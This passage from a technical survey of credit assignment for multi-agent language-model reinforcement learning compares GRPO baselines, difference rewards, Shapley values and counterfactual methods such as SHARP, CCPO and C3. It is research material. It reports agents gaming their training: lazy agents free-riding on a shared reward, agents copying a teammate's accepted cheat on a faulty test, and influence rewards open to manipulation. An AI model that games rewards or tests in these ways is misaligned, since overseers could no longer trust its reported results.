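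| OlympiadBench (maths) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The team trained with ordinary GRPO scored lower than the untrained team on all six coding and maths benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to mixing different contexts in one baseline. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, the trained team scored lower only on OlympiadBench, and by less than a point. The AIME differences between the untrained and GRPO-trained teams are also small, at one problem out of 30 in each year's set.

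Feng and colleagues compared the scores of their system, Dr. MAS, with those of AT-GRPO on three maths benchmarks, using the same base model. Dr. MAS scored higher on all three when the agents shared a model. When the agents had separate models, it scored higher on two but lower on AIME 2024, with 44.6 against 57.0. The systems differ in more than the baseline, so these scores can't show which baseline is better.

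### Free-riding and lazy agents

A shared reward also allows free-riding. Suppose the checker in the running example does a real check half the time and otherwise approves the solution unread. The team succeeds 80% of the time with a check and 60% without, so 70% overall. On average, a real check gets an advantage of +0.22 and an unread approval gets −0.22, so training favours checking. But 60% of the unread approvals still end in success and get a positive advantage. If the solver hardly ever makes a mistake, checking adds almost nothing to the reward, and a length penalty would make skipping the check the better choice.

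Liu and colleagues' bonus for using the helper function guards against one form of this problem, in which the main agent writes everything itself. Even so, the main agent often ended up adding backup code in case the helper's function was wrong.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the problem in ReMA, an earlier system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two agents take turns, and every turn gets the advantage of the whole run. After training, the reasoning agent often left its message blank or merely summarized what the meta-thinking agent had written.

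To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the balance of influence. High influence doesn't always mean a message was useful, since a wrong calculation that misleads the planner would also score highly.

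They trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn run, but only 1/6 in a successful six-turn run. Lazy runs tend to be short, so each of their turns tends to have a stronger effect on training.

This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that short runs are also penalized less when they fail, but the same division makes the penalty per turn larger. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reward and the extra penalty cancel on average. A preference for short runs therefore requires another imbalance, such as a starting point from which most runs succeed.

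Their method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two signals to the advantage. The first rewards influence, averaged over messages with similar meaning so that it depends less on wording. The second scores restarts, a new option that lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart gets +1 if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

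A 7B model trained alone with GRPO averaged 55.1% across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 58.4% for Dr. MAMR. With a 14B model, GRPO scored 58.1%, ReMA 57.2% and Dr. MAMR 62.5%. On OlympiadBench, the 7B version of Dr. MAMR scored 52.3%. Restoring the division by turns lowered this to 47.9%, removing the influence reward to 45.3%, and removing the restart reward to 50.6%. So dropping the division did help, even if the theory behind it has a gap. Rewarding influence is risky, since an agent could raise its influence reward by writing things that its teammates copy, whether or not they are correct.

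### Responsibility and imitation without training

Two studies from November 2026 found related failures in how teams of models with fixed parameters behave, but neither tested training with a shared reward.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to choose which to favour. Teams of agents, each with a project manager and eight coders, built programs that caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent using the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

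They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore problems outside their own assignment. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification. A shared reward also makes every agent answerable for the whole result, but it is not known whether training with one causes the same lapses.

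In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't always stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the team's record. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

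If the team reward came from such a test, a successful cheat would give every agent in the run a positive advantage, including any that had objected to the cheat. Vaid's agents copied one another without that incentive. An honest teammate's warning cut cheating to 20% when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% still cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

### The case for starting simple

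A shared score doesn't need a critic, restored states or a separate reward for each role. In the simulated game of Deshmukh and colleagues, it had the lowest regret when the team had only two agents. Designers of new systems still use it. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large teams without a central coordinator, includes a GRPO recipe that samples eight complete runs per task and applies each run's reward, relative to the other runs, to every decision in that run. The model learns from examples before GRPO begins, and a penalty during GRPO keeps it close to that starting point.

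Rewarding only final success can also work well if the comparisons are fair. Zhao and colleagues removed all intermediate rewards from AT-GRPO in the three puzzle tasks and rewarded only solved puzzles. With a shared 8B model, the success rate stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku, but fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path.

Training the agents together mattered much more. On Plan-Path with the 1.7B model, two agents trained separately solved 16% of tasks when combined, while two trained as a team solved 96%. Swapping the roles of the team-trained agents cut that to 6%, so each had learned a distinct job.

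It also helps to check whether a team is worth training, since ReMA did worse than one model trained alone. A team usually gets more turns than a single agent, so *MAS-OPD* (2026) includes a single agent that revises its own work over several turns as a control. When Zhao and colleagues trained such an agent, the extra turns made it worse. The 8B model scored 16.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 25.7% when it answered once.

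## Measuring an agent's worth by removing it

When a team shares one score, an agent that did nothing gets the same reward as the agent that solved the problem. To tell them apart, one can run the team again without one of its members and measure how much worse the team does.

### The difference reward

An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result without that agent. In the running example, the team succeeds 80% of the time with all three agents and 50% of the time without the planner, so the planner's difference reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The solver gets 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and the checker gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The three rewards add up to 1.3, which is more than the team's result of 0.8.

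The excess comes from gains that need more than one agent. The solver alone succeeds 40% of the time. Adding the planner raises this by 20 percentage points, adding the checker instead raises it by 10, and adding both raises it by 40, which is 10 more than their separate gains combined. The team loses the planner's 20-point gain if either the planner or the solver is removed, so both agents get full credit for it.

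| Source of success | Amount | Agents it needs | Total in the difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Planner with solver | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Checker with solver | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.8 | | 1.3 |

Difference rewards can also undercount an agent's contribution. If the team had two checkers that always caught the same mistakes, removing either one would change nothing, so both would get zero, although removing both would lower the team's reward by 0.2.

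These totals are a problem when someone compares one agent's credit with another's, but they matter less for training. The difference reward is still factored, because the planner can't affect how the team performs without it.

With GRPO, the subtraction may have no effect. If every run in a sampling group loses the same 0.5, the group mean also falls by 0.5 and the advantages don't change. The subtraction helps when the result without the agent varies from run to run for the same reasons as the result with it. For example, if the solver's solution was already right, the team succeeds with or without the checker, so the checker gets no credit for the solver's work.

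### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. If agents join the team one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the success rate when it joins. That change depends on which agents have already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Planner | Solver | Checker |
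|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver, checker | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Planner, checker, solver | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Solver, planner, checker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Solver, checker, planner | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Checker, planner, solver | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Checker, solver, planner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.083 |

The averages add up to 0.8. Each joint gain is now split equally among the agents it needs, so the planner gets half of the 0.2 and a third of the final 0.1. For *n* agents, with *v*(*S*) as the result of a smaller team *S*, the formula is

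credit of agent *i* = sum over all teams *S* without *i* of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before agent *i*.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four axioms. First, the credits add up to the team's result. Second, two agents that make the same difference to every possible team get equal credit. Third, an agent that never makes a difference gets no credit. Fourth, if the score is the sum of two scores, such as correctness and style, each agent's credit is the sum of the credits it would get under each score separately.

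These fairness conditions don't guarantee a good training signal. Suppose the planner finds a different plan that raises the planner and solver's success rate from 60% to 70% but lowers the full team's from 80% to 78%. The planner's Shapley value rises from 0.133 to 0.143, because a sixth of its weight is on the team with only the planner and solver. The planner's difference reward falls from 0.30 to 0.28, which is correct if the full team will do the work.

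The exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Averaging each agent's contribution over randomly drawn orders gives an unbiased estimate and can take fewer runs. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward, Who Gets the Blame?*, expect a few hundred orders to be enough for a stable ranking. Three hundred orders take about 6,000 runs for twenty agents. For ten agents they take about 3,000, more than the 1,024 needed for the exact calculation, so sampling saves runs only in larger teams or with fewer orders.

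The designer also has to choose what replaces the removed agent, such as an empty message, a database agent that always returns an empty table, or a smaller model doing the same job. Yang and colleagues point out that a very weak replacement makes a specialist look too valuable, while a strong one can hide a real contribution. If a small model took over the checking and the team then succeeded 70% of the time, the checker's difference reward would drop from 0.2 to 0.1.

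### SHARP

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy) is the method of *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). It trains a planner, which splits a question into subtasks, and workers, which carry them out by searching the web or running Python code. One model plays all the roles, with different instructions for each. An agent's reward for a run is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

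The team result is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The tool score is the average validity of the agent's own tool calls. A worker's marginal credit is the team result minus the result after masking that worker's contribution. Despite the method's name, this credit is a difference reward, because the method never evaluates smaller teams.

A worker whose tool calls are all valid, with a tool score of 1, would get these rewards:

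| Answer of the full team | Answer without the worker | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.8 |

Masking the planner would leave no subtasks, so its marginal credit is instead set to a constant times the average credit of its workers, with negative credits counted as zero. A harmful worker therefore lowers this term no more than a useless one does.

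One published run shows how masking works. The question was what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most Jews today. A worker found the correct answer, 92%, which is the figure for Ashkenazi Jews. When the worker's report was masked, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker's credit was +1.

The other question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that there were no formal parties at the time, and the team gave that answer. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", a party that emerged only in the 1790s. The researchers list this worker as harmful, so the answer key must have accepted "Democratic-Republican". Removing an agent measures its effect on the score, so an error in scoring can penalize an agent that got the facts right.

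Masking an agent's report also leaves its influence on the other agents' reports in place. If one worker finds a person's name and a second looks up where that person was born, the second report may still contain the name after the first is masked. The first worker then gets too little credit.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks it had not trained on.

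| System, Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO, planner and workers with a shared reward | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

SHARP's abstract reports improvements of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams. Each figure is relative to an average of several baselines, including an untrained system. SHARP's average score is 1.75 points, or about 6%, higher than that of MATPO, the closest comparison, and more than half of that gain comes from MuSiQue. With Llama-3.1-8B, SHARP averaged 25.7 against 22.7 for AceSearcher, another trained system, but scored lower on FRAMES.

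Marginal credit for the planner alone raised the MuSiQue score from 47.0 to 47.6, credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.0, and credit for both raised it to 50.8. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. That may be right, but on 200 questions the gain from either kind alone amounts to only one or two more correct answers.

The extra runs for masking nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question. Even after training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so about 83% got zero. The researchers suspect that many of the calls to these workers were unnecessary. Some may have been, but a worker also gets zero if another worker found the same fact or if the planner got the answer wrong with or without its help.

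### CCPO

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes CCPO, which uses a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that reads this reasoning and gives the final answer. To remove the Thinker, the training program shows the Solver only the original problem. For each problem, it samples four team runs and four solo runs, pairs them up, and scores the Thinker on each pair by subtracting the solo result from the team result. It then applies a smooth function to limit extreme scores and uses a GRPO-style comparison to turn the four scores into advantages.

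Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward is a weighted mix of the team result and its solo result. The weight on the team result grows with the Thinker's past contribution. For example, if the team succeeds 60% of the time on each problem and the Solver alone succeeds 40% of the time, the weight is 0.57. The weight is 0.5 if the Thinker makes no difference on average, and lower if the Thinker makes results worse.

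Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't bias the Thinker's training and can make it less noisy than using the raw team reward. But GRPO already subtracts a baseline, and CCPO's subtraction adds noise compared with GRPO's. If all four team runs succeed and the solo runs score 1, 0, 1 and 0, the differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Two of the Thinker's messages then get an advantage of about +1 and two get −1, even though all four led to a correct answer and the solo Solver never read any of them. Subtracting the average solo result would avoid this, but with pass/fail rewards the Thinker's advantages would then be the same as in ordinary GRPO. Any benefit is therefore more likely to come from the Solver's mixed score, but none of the experiments tests the subtraction and the mixed score separately.

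The results compare a shared reward with CCPO, both using GRPO, in percent:

| Model | MATH500 | MinervaMath | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 13.6 → 14.7 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
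| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

CCPO scored higher than the shared reward for all four models on MATH500 and MinervaMath. On AMC23 it scored 10 to 15 points higher with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. It scored higher with two models and lower with two on Gaokao2023, and lower in both comparisons on AIME25. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, and the model Olmo3-7B, CCPO scored lower than the shared reward even on MATH500, 84.4 to 87.0. When Olmo3-7B worked with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two methods scored almost the same on MATH500, but CCPO scored higher on AMC23, 80.0 to 72.5.

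Each number comes from a single training run. On 500 problems, a score of 75% has a standard error of about two points, so most of the MATH500 gains are no larger than chance could produce. CCPO also had the benefit of extra solo runs. Li and colleagues note that the shared reward holds up well where the Solver can solve many problems from the prompt alone. Taking the Thinker out of the trained teams lowered MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the Thinker had little to earn credit for. (The same paper also proposes SEPO, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other.)

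### What later agents read when one is missing

Chen and colleagues object to removal because a solver that normally receives a plan may behave oddly without one. Training requires a measure of how much better one message was than the other messages the same agent might have written. Removal instead compares the message with no message at all, which may never happen in practice.

In the earlier example, the team succeeds 80% of the time across all the planner's plans, good or not, and 50% of the time without a plan.

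| Plan | Success rate | Compared with the average plan | Compared with no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Other | 75% | −0.05 | +0.25 |

Both numbers in the last column are 0.30 too high for judging plans, because they include the value of having a planner at all. More runs would make the estimates of 0.35 and 0.25 more precise but wouldn't move them closer to +0.05 and −0.05.

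Chen and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, they compare what a later agent reads with and without the earlier agent. If messages are passed on word for word, the distributions of these inputs differ by at least the probability that the earlier agent writes a non-empty message. That probability is close to 1, so the distributions hardly overlap. Second, they show that the offset is at most this difference multiplied by the largest change in expected reward that the later agent's input can cause. The offset can be zero, for instance if no one reads the missing message or if the solver does equally well without it. Neither the difference nor the offset depends on the number of runs.

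The offset is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking. Subtracting a baseline from the same decision point removes the offset completely. CCPO compares only Thinker messages written for the same problem, so this objection barely applies to it.

The offset does matter when credit is compared across agents or decision points. The planner's weaker plans get +0.25, more than the checker's average of 0.2, but this doesn't show that the planner is writing well and the checker needs the training. SHARP has a related problem because it compares a worker's reward with its rewards in other runs, where it may have had a harder subtask or one the planner could have done without. SHARP also sets negative worker credits to zero before averaging them for the planner, so an offset that pushes a credit across zero changes the planner's reward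 in a way that no later subtraction can undo.

Chen and colleagues measured the offset by removing the first agent's message in a three-agent maths team on 150 problems. They separately analysed the problems where this message most influenced the final answer. In 52 of these, the sampled messages differed in value. The offset averaged only +0.02 across these 52 problems because positive and negative values mostly cancelled, but its average absolute size was 0.20. Part of that size is sampling noise, since the success rate with the agent present came from 16 runs per problem. In another 23 high-influence problems, all sampled messages were equally good, and the offset was exactly zero in 22. Replacing the message with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

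The paper's method, C3, avoids the offset by replacing a message with another one from the same agent. But the offset is an error only if the aim is to judge messages, and 0.30 is the right number to use when deciding whether to have a planner at all.

### Credit for success and blame for failure

When a run fails, its result is 0, so the Shapley values must add up to 0. If every smaller team would have failed too, each agent gets zero credit and learns nothing. Otherwise some agents get positive credit and others negative, and an agent that tried to repair the damage may get some of the negative credit. Yang and colleagues therefore propose treating failed runs differently from successful ones.

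In a successful run, each agent's Shapley value is divided among its messages. A judge, which can be a person or a language model, labels how well each message fits the agent's role, and

reward of a message = agent's credit × (1/*k* + *λ* × (label − agent's average label))

where *k* is the agent's number of messages and *λ* is at most 1/2. Suppose a solver with a credit of 0.6 writes one helpful message, labelled 1, and one neutral message, labelled 0. With *λ* at 1/2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the rewards are 0.45 and 0.15. They always add up to the agent's credit, which means that a wrong label can shift reward between an agent's own messages but can't take any from its teammates.

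In a failed run, the method looks for the first message that sent the team off course. A judge reads the first half of the record and decides whether the run could still succeed from there. If so, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A run of sixteen messages takes about four checks. Training then pairs the harmful message with a better one for the same point, which can come from a person, another model or a similar run that succeeded. Later messages are labeled separately, so an agent that tried to fix the mistake can still earn credit.

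This search can miss the first mistake if a later message repairs it. Suppose a run has eight messages, with a mistake in the second, a repair in the third and a fatal mistake in the seventh. The judge finds the run on course after four messages, so the search moves to the second half and stops at the seventh message. Missing the earlier mistake may not matter much, since the seventh message caused the failure. But halving the record is guaranteed to find the first error only if errors are never repaired, and Yang and colleagues explicitly allow for repairs. They withdrew the paper for revision in November 2025 and have since revised it, but it still has no experiments, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of training work well together.

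### When the team itself is a choice

All of these calculations start from a list of members. In many systems, an orchestrator decides during the run which agents to start, so one attempt at a problem may use two workers and the next five. The Shapley value is defined only for a fixed list, with a result for every subset of it. If the list changes between runs, the meaning of the credit changes too. In the running example, the planner's Shapley value is 0.133 when the team includes a checker and 0.1 when the team is only the planner and solver, even if the plan is word for word the same.

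One could list every agent that the orchestrator might have started and treat the unused ones as absent. This works for a small set of specialists, but not if the orchestrator writes new instructions for each sub-agent, because then nobody can list the possible members in advance.

The Shapley value is also the wrong measure for an orchestrator deciding which agents to start. Suppose that starting the checker costs as much as 0.1 of success is worth. The checker raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, so it is worth starting. But its Shapley value is only 0.083, so an orchestrator that relied on it would leave the checker out. The difference reward of 0.2 leads to the right decision, at least when the orchestrator considers one agent at a time. With two identical checkers, each would have a difference reward of zero, and an orchestrator that dropped both for that reason would lose the whole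 0.2.

Removal also assumes that the orchestrator does not respond to the missing report. In a real run, it could send out another worker, and the team might lose much less than it does in the masked run.

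## Measuring a message's worth by replacing it

Judging a plan requires comparing it with other plans the planner could have written for the same problem. The direct way is to go back to the moment when the planner acted, substitute another of its plans, and let the rest of the team finish. This takes many extra runs, so other methods estimate the outcome by fitting a simple formula to past rewards or training a model to predict them.

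### C3: trying the alternatives

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues turn the direct comparison into a training method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). It works like this:

1. A fixed copy of the current model runs the team, and the program saves the record as it stood before each message.
2. At a decision point, the agent writes several alternative messages from exactly the same context.
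3. The program restores the saved record, inserts one alternative and lets the later agents finish. It can do this several times per alternative.
4. The value of an alternative is the average final reward of its continuations.
5. The advantage is that value minus the average value of the other alternatives:

advantage of message *j* = value of *j* − mean value of the other messages from the same decision point

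Alternatives with more continuations count for more in the mean. Leaving a message out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. With four alternatives, including the message would shrink every advantage by a quarter.

For a team of two, Chen and colleagues nest the alternatives. The first agent writes two plans, and the second writes four solutions to each. The eight solutions are alternatives to one another within each plan, and they also serve as the continuations of the plans. Suppose they score as follows:

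| Plan | Rewards of its four solutions | Advantage of the plan | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 | 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |

The one correct solution to plan B gets the largest advantage because the other solutions to that plan failed. Under MAGRPO's shared score, both that solution and the bad plan behind it would have received +0.5.

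The tree has 10 messages, two plans and eight solutions. Eight separate runs of the same team would have 16.

### When a restart is exact

C3 is unbiased if restarting from the saved record gives the same distribution of outcomes as restarting from the true situation. The record must therefore contain everything that affects the later agents, or the program must be able to resample whatever is missing from the correct distribution.

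Chen and colleagues' teams meet this condition because each prompt consists of the task, earlier messages and a fixed template. A team that uses tools can also meet it if the program logs what each tool received, returned and changed. If a tool's output is random, the program can call the tool again after each restart, which adds noise but no bias.

Restarting from the text alone can easily make the comparison unfair, because the text may omit state that affects the outcome. If the solver's code deletes a file in the original run, the file is still missing after the restart, so every alternative solution starts from a worse position than the original did. An agent's private notes or a changed web page can cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming there is hidden state unless one can show that the record is complete.

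With language models, the way a response is restarted can also affect the credit estimate. While a model writes, the software keeps a numerical summary of the text so far. Feeding the saved text back in rebuilds that summary with slightly different rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured this by restarting models mid-response. When two tokens were almost equally likely, feeding the text back in changed the credit estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating an exact restart. Even two exact restarts disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, so a single continuation is a poor measure of a token's worth.

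This should matter less for C3 because it restarts between messages. The next agent reads its prompt from the beginning in a normal run too, so no half-written message loses its summary. Chen and colleagues describe the difference Matteson found as close to zero on average, which would make it mostly extra noise.

After a message is replaced, the later agents have to act again, so an evaluation can't just insert the new message and keep the rest of the old record. *The Replay Gap* (2026) tested a version of this shortcut for agents that switch to a different model partway through a task. About three quarters of early switches changed the next action, compared with 35% and 6% in the two sets of matched controls. Evaluating from the old record then meant judging 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that never occurred.

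### How much noise is left

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Let σ² be the variance of the final reward once a message is fixed. With *n* alternatives and *c* continuations each, the message's own average has variance σ²/*c*. The average of the others has variance σ²/(*c*(*n* − 1)), and the two add up to

variance of the advantage = σ² × *n* / (*c* × (*n* − 1))

The formula doesn't include the number of agents. In six teams with 2 to 10 decision points, Chen and colleagues observed noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value.

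In the running example, the true advantages of the plans are +0.05 and −0.05, and the average σ² is about 0.16. With four plans and four continuations each, the standard deviation of each estimate is 0.23, more than four times the size of the true advantages. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 84 continuations per plan.

So it matters how much the alternatives really differ. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had the first agent of each team write four messages and continued each one four times. They split the continuations into two halves, ranked the messages using each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

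| Team | Decision points | Correlation between halves | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 2 agents taking two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
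| 10-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

From the 2-agent chain to the 10-agent chain, the noise roughly doubled, but the real differences between messages shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the longest chain only restates the problem, and nine others act after it, including a critic, a reviser and a checker. A clumsy restatement probably makes little difference to the answer. In that case, the correlation is near zero because there was hardly any credit to assign, not because C3 failed.

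Two agents taking two turns each had a much higher correlation than three agents taking one turn each, so the number of turns isn't the whole explanation either.

These figures cover only the first message in each team. Later messages in a long chain may matter more, and they have fewer agents after them to add noise. The correlations also leave out every problem where all four messages got the same score in one of the halves. This excluded about a third of the problems for most teams and two thirds for the pair that took turns.

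To match the 2-agent chain's correlation, the 10-agent chain would need over a hundred continuations per message in each half, instead of two. Those runs would be better used on other messages.

### C3 and a trained critic

A critic predicts rewards, so it can score a message without extra runs. Many critics predict one value for each decision point. That value can serve as a baseline, but it can't rank alternative messages because they all get the same value.

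Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small language model as a critic that reads the context and the message together. They trained it on 1,600 messages from the 2-agent chain, with four continuations each. They then compared its rankings of the messages with those from 16 fresh continuations per message, on problems the critic had not seen.

On average, the critic's rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with this reference, while C3's rankings, based on its own four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69. Rankings from a second set of 16 continuations reached a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference, so C3 was close to the practical limit. Training the critic on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

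This is good evidence against small critics trained on little data, but a large language model trained as a critic might do better. The messages also differed most in the 2-agent chain. With four continuations, C3's own rankings would be much less reliable in the longer chains.

### What C3 adds in training

The main training experiment used a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which solves the problem, both based on Qwen3-4B. Each method got eight final rewards per maths problem. MAGRPO gave both agents the same score, while MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, used a critic that reads all agents' inputs. Messages could be at most 512 tokens long. The results are averages over five training runs, in percent:

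| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead of 8.3 points over MAGRPO on MATH500 is far larger than the variation between training runs. The other differences from MAGRPO are small enough to be due to chance. Scores on CMATH and GSM8K have little room to improve, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

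A second experiment allowed 2,048 tokens per message, and there the gains were much smaller:

| Method | MATH500 | Minerva-Math | AMC23 | AIME 2024–25 | Average | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 28.6 | 63.0 | – |
| MAPPO | 88.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 | 192 million |
| MAGRPO, before it collapsed | 89.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 30.1 | 64.0 | – |
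| C3 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 30.6 | 65.3 | 120 million |

The untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500 with the longer limit, more than the C3 team scored after training with the shorter one. Much of the difficulty in the first experiment was therefore probably finishing within 512 tokens. C3 may have taught the agents to divide a limited number of tokens well, which is real cooperation but not the same as getting better at mathematics.

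More than half of C3's average gain in the second experiment comes from AMC23. Each method had only one training run, so another run could have changed the methods' ranking. MAGRPO's run collapsed near the end, when its responses grew to the token limit and its MATH500 accuracy fell to 1.9%.

C3 used 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO, about what one would expect from 10 messages instead of 16. With a third agent, a Verifier, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and 40% fewer than MAGRPO, and still had the highest MATH500 score.

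### COSAC: fitting the reward instead

C3 needs a final reward for every continuation. Scoring one takes almost no work if a program compares the answer with an answer key, but much more if a person or a large reward model has to read an essay. COSAC, Deshmukh and colleagues' method, learns from the rewards of ordinary team runs and needs no additional ones.

The training program first sorts each agent's messages into a few categories. It then models the team reward as a sum with one term per agent:

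predicted reward = score of message 1 + score of message 2 + … + score of message *K*

Every message in a category has the same score. The program finds the scores by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large scores. The penalty stops a category that appeared once, in a lucky run, from getting an extreme score.

To credit an agent, the program keeps its message and has the later agents write several new continuations. It looks up the continuations' predicted rewards without submitting anything for scoring, then averages them. It then resamples the agent's message and repeats the process. The advantage is the difference between the two averages. Earlier agents' scores are the same in both averages, so they cancel out.

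What remains has two parts. The direct effect is the score of the agent's message minus the average score of the messages it writes. The indirect effect is the change in the later agents' expected scores. Suppose a planner writes detailed plans half the time and brief ones half the time, and the fitted scores are:

| Agent | Message | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Detailed plan | 0.1 |
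| Planner | Brief plan | 0 |
| Solver | Full solution | 0.7 |
| Solver | Short solution | 0.3 |

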